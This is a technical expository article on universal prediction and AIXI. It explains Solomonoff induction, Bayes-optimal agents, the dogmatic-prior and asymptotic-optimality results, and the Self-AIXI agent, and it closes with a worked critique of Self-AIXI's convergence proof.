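# Self-predictive universal agents and neural networks trained to approximate universal prediction

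## Background: Solomonoff prediction, AIXI and what is proved about them

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that begins with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, learns to predict them, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, with sequential decision theory. AIXI predicts by taking a weighted average over every hypothesis that a computer could run, and it chooses actions by searching through every possible future. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a standard of comparison and as a starting point for designs that replace part of it with learned prediction. These designs include agents that predict their own behaviour instead of searching through possible futures, and neural networks that learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor.

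### Agents, environments and value

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors, observes through cameras and other sensors, and receives its reward from a human supervisor.

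An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of the next percept e after a history h and an action a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of the next action. Alternating the two produces a probability distribution over whole histories, written ν^π. The agent does not know the true environment, written μ. In the theory of AIXI, the next percept may depend on the entire history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next step (a Markov decision process). The environment may also contain traps from which no action leads back.

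Agents usually count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

V^π_ν(h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor (1 − γ) keeps values in the same range. The Q-value Q^π_ν(h, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a now and following π afterwards. The Bellman equations link the two:

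V^π_ν(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Q^π_ν(h, a)

Q^π_ν(h, a) = Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V^π_ν(hae) ]

The first equation averages over the agent's next action. The second equation averages over the environment's reply and adds the immediate reward to the value of the longer history hae. For an optimal policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average in the first equation, which gives V*_ν(h) = max_a Q*_ν(h, a). An optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

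Discounting also fixes how far ahead an agent effectively looks. At γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Prediction is easier to state without actions. Suppose an unknown source μ produces a sequence of symbols, and the task is to give probabilities for the next one. Take a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

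M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. A ten-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so short explanations count for much more than long ones. To predict, divide M of the longer string by M of the string already seen. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights.

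The same predictor can also be described as a Bayesian mixture over a class that contains every computable probability distribution. Each distribution μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x, up to a constant factor. Most of the theory depends on this inequality, called dominance.

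Its first consequence concerns log-loss, the number of bits that a predictor needs to encode the data. M needs at most K(μ) bits more than the true source would, however long the sequence grows. The expected excess is the KL divergence, which in natural-logarithm units is at most K(μ) ln 2. At each step the KL divergence is at least as large as the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, so the squared errors obey the same limit:

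Σ_t E[ Σ_x ( M(x | past) − μ(x | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats it as the main justification for using the predictor on long sequences of low complexity.

The left side sums infinitely many terms and the right side is a finite number, so the expected squared error must converge to zero. If it kept returning to any fixed positive value, the sum would eventually exceed the right side. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the right side is about 693, so the expected squared error can be 0.01 or more at no more than about 69,300 steps.

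For a source without randomness, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol it considers most likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the probability M assigns to the whole sequence falls by at least half. That probability never drops below 2^(−K), so there can be at most K wrong guesses. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the probabilities M assigns to wrong continuations add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 over the whole sequence.

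None of these bounds determines when the errors happen. Leike points out that M's probability for the correct next symbol can approach 1 more slowly than any computable function, even though the number of mistakes stays small. After a long stretch of data, the loss still to come depends on how much remains to learn. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* relates this loss to something like the complexity of μ given the data already seen, plus a correction term.

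### Merging of opinions

A stronger sense of learning concerns the whole future at once. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the next flip, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01. Over an infinite series of flips it is 1, because the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly one half" has probability 1 for the fair coin and probability 0 for the other.

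In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions. Suppose a predictor gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true source. Then, with probability one, the total variation distance between the predictor's and the source's forecasts of the entire remaining future goes to zero as data accumulate. Roughly, this is because the ratio between the two probabilities of the observed data converges to a positive number, whereas it would keep changing if the forecasts kept disagreeing.

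Dominance implies the condition, so a Bayesian mixture that gives the true source any positive weight (a grain of truth) merges with it, and M merges with every computable source. Leike gives the example of an observer who sees only finitely many ravens. If all ravens are black, the predictor's probability that all ravens are black, including the unseen ones, still tends to 1.

The condition excludes some sources, such as a coin whose bias no program can compute. M does not merge with such a source in this strong sense, but it still predicts the next flip well nearly every time, because computable biases come arbitrarily close to the true one.

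Total variation distance is useful for agents because it limits errors in value. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values of two policy-environment pairs differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over histories.

### AIXI

AIXI extends the mixture to sources that respond to actions. The mixture environment ξ averages all environments in a class, weighted by how plausible each is after the history:

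ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a). Environments that predicted the percept well gain weight, and the others lose it. In AIXI proper the class contains every computable environment, together with some that programs can only approximate from below, and the starting weights are 2^(−K(ν)). The agent then takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value in this mixture:

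AIXI(h) = argmax_a Q*_ξ(h, a)

Any rule for breaking ties will do. The definition also makes sense for smaller classes and other weights, and *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) calls this general form AIξ.

Most of the work in computing Q*_ξ comes from the star, which means that the agent acts optimally after its first action. To evaluate an action, the agent must therefore find the best next action for every percept that could follow, and so on up to the horizon. Unrolling the Bellman equations for ξ gives a nested expression called expectimax, which alternates between maximising over actions and summing over percepts. With two actions and two percepts, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so ten steps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves and twenty give about a trillion. At the 459 steps required for γ = 0.99, the tree would have around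 10²⁷⁶ leaves, and the agent would have to compute a probability from ξ for each one. Catt and colleagues object to the size of this search and also to its wastefulness, since an agent in an uncertain environment must search again after each new observation.

The search accounts for what the agent would learn along the way. Suppose the class contains two environments. In both, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B always gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The agent gives the first environment a weight of 0.2, with γ = 0.9. Taking A forever is worth 0.5. Trying B once reveals the true environment. With probability 0.2 the agent then gets 1 forever, and otherwise it gets no reward for one step and returns to A, which is worth 0.45. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, so the agent tries B without needing a separate rule for exploration.

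If the weight on the first environment starts at 0.05, however, the same sum is about 0.48, so the agent takes A. Since A gives the same reward in both environments, the resulting history never changes the weights, and the agent takes A forever. If the first environment is the true one, the agent gets only half of the achievable reward at every step.

### What AIXI is guaranteed to do

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction, meaning that after every history, no policy has a higher value in the mixture ξ. The other designs are mostly attempts to match this guarantee.

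Maximal intelligence in the sense of Shane Legg and Hutter is the same fact in different words. They proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its value in every environment of the class, weighted by the prior:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V^π_ν

taken before the first step. But values average in the same way that environments do, so this sum equals V^π_ξ, and the policy that maximizes one maximizes the other. AIXI has the highest score only as long as the measure uses the same weights w as the agent.

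If the true environment μ has positive weight in the class, ξ and μ merge along the histories that any fixed policy produces, and the estimated value of that policy converges to its true value. AIXI thus learns how well its own behaviour will do. This result is on-policy, so it does not extend to actions the agent never takes. In the toy class, the agent that always chooses A predicts its own reward perfectly but remains permanently wrong about B.

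The self-optimizing theorem is the main result on when AIXI reaches the best achievable value. Leike calls it a source of great confusion, because Hutter's statement left unclear which histories it concerns. In the explicit version, a policy π interacts with the true environment μ and generates a history. If there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, along this history, the value of π_t approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class, then AIXI's value in μ also approaches the optimal value along the same history.

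The condition is hard to meet because the same policies must do well in all the environments. In the toy class, it fails on the history A, A, A, … because no policy brings the loss to zero in both environments. A policy that never tries B loses 0.5 in the first environment, and a policy that tries B immediately loses 0.05 in the second. If another policy had generated the history and tried B once, AIXI would have identified the environment and acted optimally from then on.

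The theorem is known to apply to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which every state remains reachable from every other, but only for agents whose effective horizon keeps growing. In the toy class, too, the loss from one trial shrinks as γ approaches 1. Catt and colleagues concede that with a constant γ, there may be no widely recognized class of environments that meets the condition. Hutter showed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal model can be self-optimizing in general for the class of all computable environments.

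Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. For any policy, there are environments that reward exactly its choices and penalize any departure from them, so no other policy can match it in every environment.

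### Incomputability

A program can approach M(x) from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, but it has no general way to tell how close it is. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike proved that it is not limit computable, so no algorithm can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is sure to settle eventually on the right one. Versions of AIXI that may fall short of the optimum by a fixed ε are limit computable. Any practical design has to give up some of the ideal's properties, so it is fair to judge a design by which of them it preserves.

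### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of universal machine determines which programs count as short. This hardly affects prediction in the long run, because switching machines changes K, and with it the error bounds, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that the choice can affect AIXI's behavior even in the long run.

The main construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built from any computable policy π. It puts about half of the total weight on an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. Ordinary ξ gets a small weight of order ε. The two produce identical percepts while the agent follows π, so the agent never gets evidence against the first environment. It therefore follows π after every history at which it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so. For example, if π predicts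 only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and each correct bit gives reward 1, AIXI keeps getting a third of the possible reward, while guessing at random would get half.

On the dogmatic machine, a program that simulates the original machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the original one has to include a description of π and can be much longer. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also show that changing the prior can push AIXI's Legg-Hutter score, measured with the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

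Some settings avoid this problem. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at sequence prediction under any universal prior, because threats about the distant future do not affect it. Bayes-optimal agents also converge to optimal behaviour in ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon.

### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality is defined without reference to the prior and requires good behaviour only in the limit. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current history converges to zero with probability one. Strong asymptotic ε-optimality requires only that the gap eventually stay within ε. Weak asymptotic optimality requires that the gap converge to zero on average over time, which allows infinitely many mistakes if they become rare enough.

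Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak criterion in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. His argument uses an environment in which one action gives a reward of ½ and the other, an exploratory action, leads through a long stretch of zero rewards and back. If AIXI explored there infinitely often, its true value at the start of each stretch would be close to zero, and by on-policy convergence its own estimate would be too. But the true environment keeps at least its initial weight w(μ), and the optimal value there is ½, so the estimate can never fall below w(μ)/2. Hence AIXI stops exploring at some point. A second environment is identical up to that point but afterwards offers a better reward to an agent that explores. AIXI never discovers this reward, so its value stays ½ below the optimum from then on.

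*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the failure as a possible consequence of a bad choice of prior. Orseau's result is stronger because it holds for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments. For any such prior, the agent fails in some environment because it stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that every deterministic policy, not only AIXI, fails the strong criterion in the class of deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof is similar. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking long runs of "down", so it fails in an otherwise identical environment where one such run makes a reward of 1 available forever. They also showed that no computable deterministic policy meets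 even the weak criterion, since a computable environment can simulate the policy and reward only the actions it does not take.

Incomputable agents can satisfy the weak criterion, though. For constant γ, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that satisfies it by exploring at random in bursts that grow rarer and longer. For some discount functions with a fast-growing horizon, no policy satisfies it. Several later agents add exploration to the Bayesian scheme, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys and tests a number of them. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts optimally for it over an effective horizon, and then draws again. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes an agent called Inq that uses randomness to satisfy even the strong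 criterion.

Asymptotic optimality may not be a very desirable property for an agent. All these definitions compare a policy with the best that is still possible from its current history, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on. Catt gives a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, because exploring everything includes trying whatever destroys it. Catt and colleagues cite this result in choosing not to use asymptotic optimality as their standard, and instead ask whether a new agent's value converges to AIXI's.

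## Self-AIXI: choosing actions with a model of one's own behaviour

AIXI has to search because it values each action by assuming that all its later actions will be the best available. Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that instead learns from its past actions how it tends to behave, predicts that it will keep behaving that way, and takes the action that leads to the most reward given this prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

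### The self-model

Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. The first is the mixture environment ξ, which works exactly as it does in AIXI. The second is the self-model ζ, which averages all the policies in some class:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

The weight ω(π | h) measures how plausible it is, after history h, that the agent is following policy π. Before the first step the weights come from a prior, which might favour simple policies. After each action a, Bayes' rule updates them:

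ω(π | h, a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

A policy's weight doubles if it gave the action twice the probability that ζ did, and becomes zero permanently if it gave the action zero probability.

An agent can be uncertain about its own policy even though it could in principle look up its decision rule, because the rule gives an action only once the agent has computed the relevant Q-values. Computing these for every possible future history would bring back the search, so the agent uses a self-model instead.

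Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately, using percepts to reweight environments and actions to reweight policies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) expresses this separation as an independence assumption, under which the joint prior weight of a policy and an environment is the product of their separate weights. Self-AIXI's own actions therefore never count as evidence about which environment it is in.

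### Valuing and choosing an action

To value an action, Self-AIXI considers every pairing of a policy π with an environment ν. For each pair, it takes the expected discounted reward of performing the action in ν and following π from then on. It then averages over all the pairs:

Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h, a) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q^π_ν(h, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest result:

Self-AIXI(h) = argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a)

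The environment returns a percept, which updates the weights w. The action goes to the self-model as new data and updates the weights ω, and then the cycle repeats.

The policy weights in the double sum are already updated on the action under consideration. Catt and colleagues wrote ω(π | h) instead, which omits that update. Wyeth and colleagues note that this was probably unintended, because it conflicts with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper. The difference can change what the agent does, as the example below shows.

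Self-AIXI maximizes over only its next action, but the Q-value it maximizes includes both the next reward and all the rewards it expects later if it behaves as its self-model predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, for a closely related agent, that this differs from planning with a horizon of one step, which would count only the next reward.

### A two-step example

Suppose the agent plays a series of two-step episodes. It knows the rules, so only the self-model matters, and it adds up the rewards within each episode without discounting. The action "up" always gives a reward of 0.2. The action "down" gives a reward of 1 if it follows another "down" in the same episode, and 0 otherwise.

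Assume the self-model predicts that the agent will go "up" again after a first "up", and let p be the probability it gives to a second "down" after a first one. Then:

Q(up) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

Q(down) = 0 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

Self-AIXI picks "down" only if p exceeds 0.25. AIXI assumes that it will play the second step optimally, so it compares 1 for "down" with 0.4 for "up" and always picks "down". An agent that counted only the next reward would compare 0 for "down" with 0.2 for "up" and always pick "up".

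Where does p come from? Suppose the class contains two policies. Both choose the first action by tossing a fair coin, and both go "up" after "up". They differ only after a first "down": π₁ then goes "down" again with probability 0.9, and π₂ does so with probability 0.1. Let π₁ start with a weight of 0.25. Then

p = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

and Q(down) is 0.44, so the agent goes "down". Both policies gave this action a probability of one half, so the weights stay the same. At the second step the agent compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 0.2 and goes "down" again. The self-model had given this action a probability of only 0.3, and Bayes' rule now raises the weight of π₁ to

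0.25 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.75

At the start of the next episode, p is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and Q(down) is 0.76. After another pair of "down" actions, p rises to about 0.87 and Q(down) to about 0.90.

The agent never had to plan both steps together. The second choice was easy once the first "down" had happened, and the self-model's record of that choice then made the first "down" look better. But with a starting weight of 0.1 for π₁, p would be 0.18 and the agent would go "up", which gives the self-model no evidence about what follows a "down".

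In this class p can never exceed 0.9, although the agent goes "down" every time. Neither candidate matches the agent's behaviour, so the self-model can only approach the better of the two. To predict itself perfectly in the long run, the agent needs a class that contains its own policy. This is the grain-of-truth condition applied to actions.

The two candidates gave the first "down" the same probability, so the update that Catt and colleagues left out made no difference. Now suppose π₁ starts an episode with "down" 90% of the time, π₂ does so 10% of the time, and π₁ has a weight of 0.15. Without the update, p is 0.22 and Q(down) is about 0.38, so the agent goes "up". With the update, the agent reasons that if it goes "down" now, it is probably following π₁. The weight of π₁ rises to 0.135 / 0.22, or about 0.61. Then p is about 0.59 and Q(down) is about 0.67, so the agent goes "down".

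Wyeth and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal and evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist considers only what an action causes, while an evidential one also considers what the action would be evidence of. Here, going "down" is evidence about the agent itself.

### Why the choices improve on the self-model

If the agent drew its next action at random from ζ and continued to follow ζ, its value in ξ would be the average of the Q-values, weighted by ζ's probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so

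max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) ≥ Σ_a ζ(a | h) · Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) = V^ζ_ξ(h)

Self-AIXI takes the action on the left, so its choice is at least as good as ζ's. In the first episode of the example, ζ chooses each first action half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.42, while Self-AIXI's choice is worth 0.44.

The equality in this line depends on the updated policy weights. With the weights that Catt and colleagues wrote, the average of the Q-values generally differs from the value of ζ, so the argument fails.

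The same inequality holds after every later history, so applying it at each step shows that using Self-AIXI's rule forever has at least as much expected value under the mixture ξ as following ζ forever. This is the standard policy improvement argument from reinforcement learning. If ξ is wrong about the true environment, however, the action with the highest Q-value may be worse than the one ζ would have taken.

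The self-model then learns the improvement because the improved actions are its training data. Suppose the agent's own policy is in the class with a prior weight of 1/1024, and that the agent never acts at random. The argument that limits the mistakes of Solomonoff's predictor then applies to actions too. Since 1/1024 is (1/2)^10, ζ's most likely action can be wrong at most ten times, though the bound again doesn't determine when those mistakes happen.

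Once the self-model ζ has learned to predict the agent's improved behaviour, the estimated values of early actions assume good later actions, and this can make a different early action the best one. The agent may stop improving before it reaches AIXI's level, because ζ learns only about histories that the agent actually produces.

A sufficiently rich self-model can also predict the agent's future improvements. In ordinary on-policy learning, a policy's value usually means the reward it would earn if it stayed the same. But Self-AIXI's history records its behaviour improving, and ζ can learn and extend this pattern. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such an agent "self-learning aware". If the class contains all computable policies, ζ becomes a Solomonoff predictor for actions. Catt and colleagues note that this predictor is powerful enough to represent the process of evaluating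 and improving a policy.

### What remains of the search

Self-AIXI keeps only the first maximum in expectimax and replaces the later ones with averages under ζ. The number of possible futures stays the same, because Wyeth and colleagues define the Q-value as a sum over all sequences of later actions and percepts.

But averages are much easier to estimate than nested maxima. The agent can simulate many futures, drawing each percept from ξ and each action from ζ, and average their discounted sums of rewards. With values between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 simulated futures has a standard error of at most 0.005, however many futures are possible. At γ = 0.99, following each one for 459 steps takes about 4.6 million simulated steps per action, far fewer than the number of leaves in the full tree. With nested maxima, the agent would have to work out the best action at every simulated step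 before it could continue. Catt and colleagues note more generally that on-policy values are typically easier to estimate than optimal ones.

The simulation still needs probabilities from ξ and ζ. If these mixtures range over all computable environments and policies, no program can compute them, so Self-AIXI is incomputable, like AIXI. Smaller classes avoid this, but a direct calculation would still have to evaluate every policy in the class and track its weight. Catt and colleagues suggest borrowing from context tree weighting, an algorithm that computes a mixture over a very large number of simple sequence models without going through them one by one. They built a small agent this way for their experiments.

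*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) classifies Self-AIXI as an agent that does not plan but is still model-based. Self-AIXI estimates the value of actions by simulating a model of itself inside a model of the environment, and it could not value any action without the environment model.

Giving up the optimization also changes how the agent explores, because Self-AIXI values information only if its self-model predicts that the agent will use it. In the earlier example with actions A and B, AIXI tried the uncertain action B because it planned to act on what it learned. Now suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will choose between A and B by tossing a coin at every later step, whatever happens. Trying B then has no effect on later rewards. B's value is about 0.34 and A's is about 0.37, so Self-AIXI takes A.

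### AlphaZero and MuZero

Catt and colleagues present Self-AIXI as a theoretical counterpart to AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind that also learn to predict their own improved choices. Catt and colleagues argue that this technique works well in practice but previously had only a heuristic justification.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which uses a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that simulates many continuations. The search favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability and value and which the search has seldom tried. The program converts the number of times the search visited each move into a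 new set of probabilities, and chooses its move from these. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to those from the search, and the adjusted network guides the next search.

With this guidance, AlphaZero could search very selectively. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while the leading conventional program, Stockfish, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games they played.

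MuZero extends the method to games whose rules the program is not given. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict rewards, values and the search's own move probabilities up to five steps ahead. The program still searches when it plays, using 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

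Like AlphaZero and MuZero, Self-AIXI repeatedly improves on a prediction and then learns to predict the improvement. The amount of improvement per cycle differs because AlphaZero and MuZero search many moves deep, while Self-AIXI uses a single maximization. Wyeth and colleagues call Self-AIXI an extreme case of the approach for this reason. Self-AIXI also learns by updating exact Bayesian weights instead of adjusting a network by gradient descent.

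Two experiments by Schrittwieser and colleagues are relevant to whether so little search could be enough. In Atari games, the fully trained MuZero still played well when it chose moves from the network's probabilities alone. Additional search helped only slightly, levelling off at around 100 simulations, and they concluded that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. But in Go, search continued to help much more. They suggested that the small gains in Atari may be partly due to errors in the learned model, which would make deeper search less useful.

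The second experiment reduced the search during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions. Of their tests, this is the closest to Self-AIXI's single step. Performance was much higher with more simulations, so a small improvement step can work but may give much worse results.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines intermediate agents that maximize over their next k actions and rely on the self-model after that. At first such an agent plans k steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict this behaviour, the values at the end of the search already reflect k steps of planning, so the agent effectively plans 2k steps ahead, and so on. With k = 2, the agent in the example would choose "down" immediately, whatever the value of p. If the reward of 1 required three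 "down" actions in a row, its first choice would again depend on the self-model's prediction of the third action.

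## Does Self-AIXI converge to AIXI?

Catt and colleagues tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, even though it never searches. Their main theorem compares the value of continuing with Self-AIXI from the current history with the value of switching to AIXI at that point, both computed in the mixture environment ξ. They claimed that the expected difference tends to zero, whichever environment in the class is the true one. The theorem is false as stated. Its proof relies on a condition about actions the agent does not take, and in explicit counterexamples this condition fails and Self-AIXI's value stays well below AIXI's forever. Kim and Lee later proved a related guarantee for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random.

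### The 2023 argument

π_S denotes the policy that Self-AIXI follows. The idea behind the proof comes from the Bellman equations. A policy is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, where the Q-values assume that the same policy will make all later choices. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, applies this to a close relative of Self-AIXI, which would be optimal if its beliefs matched its own policy and the environment exactly. However, a real self-model has to learn, and it learns only from the histories that the agent produces.

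The first step of the proof is to show that the self-model ζ merges with the agent's policy π_S. Suppose the policy class contains π_S, so that ζ has a grain of truth. Let D(h) be the total variation distance, after history h, between the distributions over futures under π_S and under ζ, with ξ supplying the percepts in both. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which then applies to actions just as it does to percepts, D(h) tends to zero along the histories that π_S produces.

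The next quantity is the one-step gap:

max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) − V^ζ_ξ(h)

This is what the agent expects to gain by choosing its next action itself instead of drawing it from ζ. Catt and colleagues show that this gain is at most D(h). It is zero once ζ predicts that the agent will take the best action.

The harder part is to get from a small one-step gap to a small total gap, which is the whole distance to the optimum:

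Δ(h) = V*_ξ(h) − V^ζ_ξ(h)

For any given action, the optimal Q-value and ζ's Q-value include the same immediate reward. They differ only in what follows, which the discount factor γ shrinks. Therefore

Δ(h) ≤ (one-step gap at h) + γ · max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · Δ(hae)

The total gap appears again on the right, one step later, but it is the gap after whichever action makes it largest, and the agent may never take that action. The argument would be almost finished if it were the gap after the action the agent actually takes.

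### The off-policy condition

Catt and colleagues deal with this by assumption. They call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

E[ max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · Δ(hae) ] ≤ (1 + α) · E[ Δ(hae) ]

for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. The expectations are over the histories that the policy produces in ξ, and on the right the policy also chooses the action a. The left side is the expected distance from the optimum if the agent deviated once, in the worst possible way. The right side is the expected distance after the agent's usual action. The condition allows the first to be only slightly larger than the second.

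The rest is short. Suppose the expected one-step gap stays below β from some time on, and let δ be the largest expected total gap from then on. The two inequalities give δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, and so

δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the denominator is 0.055, so the total gap is at most about 18 times β. Since β can be made arbitrarily small by waiting long enough, the total gap tends to zero.

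This result holds on average over the mixture ξ. It also holds in the true environment μ because, by dominance, the expected gap under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the expected gap under ξ. A further theorem compares the rewards the two agents would earn in μ. It requires ξ to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI's history, which is another assumption about behaviour the agent may never have tried.

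The off-policy condition is demanding. At γ = 0.9, the gap after the worst deviation can be at most 11% larger than the gap along the agent's path, and at γ = 0.99 at most 1% larger. If the gap along the path is zero, it must also be zero after every other action the agent could take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition "slightly unnatural" and point out that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy class and environment class.

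Catt and colleagues also leave the condition out of their main theorem, which is about μ. The proof of that theorem combines the dominance step with the theorem about ξ, which does state the condition, so the main theorem needs it too. The same applies to their claim that Self-AIXI reaches maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence, which is the main theorem in different notation.

### A trap in the two-step example

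The earlier two-step example, in which "up" gives a reward of 0.2 and only a second "down" gives a reward of 1, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent's policy class contains only two policies, π_S and σ. In each episode, σ chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin. It goes "up" after "up", and after a first "down" it goes "down" again with probability 0.1.

Suppose π_S always opens with "up". To value a first "down", the agent updates its self-model on that action. This rules out π_S, which never opens with "down", and leaves σ. The probability p of a second "down" is therefore 0.1, and

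Q(down) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Q(up) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

So the agent does open with "up", as supposed. If it went "down" once, it would go "down" again, because 1 is more than 0.2, but it never goes "down" the first time.

Meanwhile, the self-model becomes an excellent predictor. Each time the agent opens with "up", the odds in favour of π_S over σ double, so ten episodes multiply them by 1,024. The one-step gap tends to zero, as the proof requires, but the total gap does not, because the agent gets 0.4 per episode and AIXI would get 1.

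A larger prior weight on π_S would not help, because even a weight of 0.999 falls to zero when the agent considers a first "down". The formula that Catt and colleagues wrote leaves out the evidential update, but it has the same problem with a different rival. Suppose the rival always goes "up" and π_S starts with a weight of 0.1. The two policies differ only after a first "down", which never happens, so their weights never change. p is again 0.1, and the agent goes "up" forever.

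### Two steps in the proof

Two steps of the 2023 proof need a closer look. The first treats V^π_S_ξ(h), the value of π_S in ξ, as equal to max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a), but the two quantities are different. The maximum is the value of choosing one action as Self-AIXI would and then following ζ, whereas V^π_S_ξ(h) is the value of choosing every action as Self-AIXI would.

This slip is harmless. The policy improvement argument gives

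V^π_S_ξ(h) ≥ max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) ≥ V^ζ_ξ(h)

The values at the two ends belong to policies whose futures are a distance D(h) apart, so these values differ by at most D(h). The maximum lies between them, so the one-step gap is at most D(h), as Catt and colleagues claimed, and along the agent's own histories the two quantities they equated do converge.

The second step has a real problem. Catt and colleagues state their lemma about total gaps for a single policy, which supplies both the values and the histories, but their convergence proof applies it to the values of ζ on the histories of π_S. The algebra still holds, because it works for histories from any source. But the off-policy condition must then concern the gap between AIXI and the self-model ζ, and the theorem assumes it for π_S instead.

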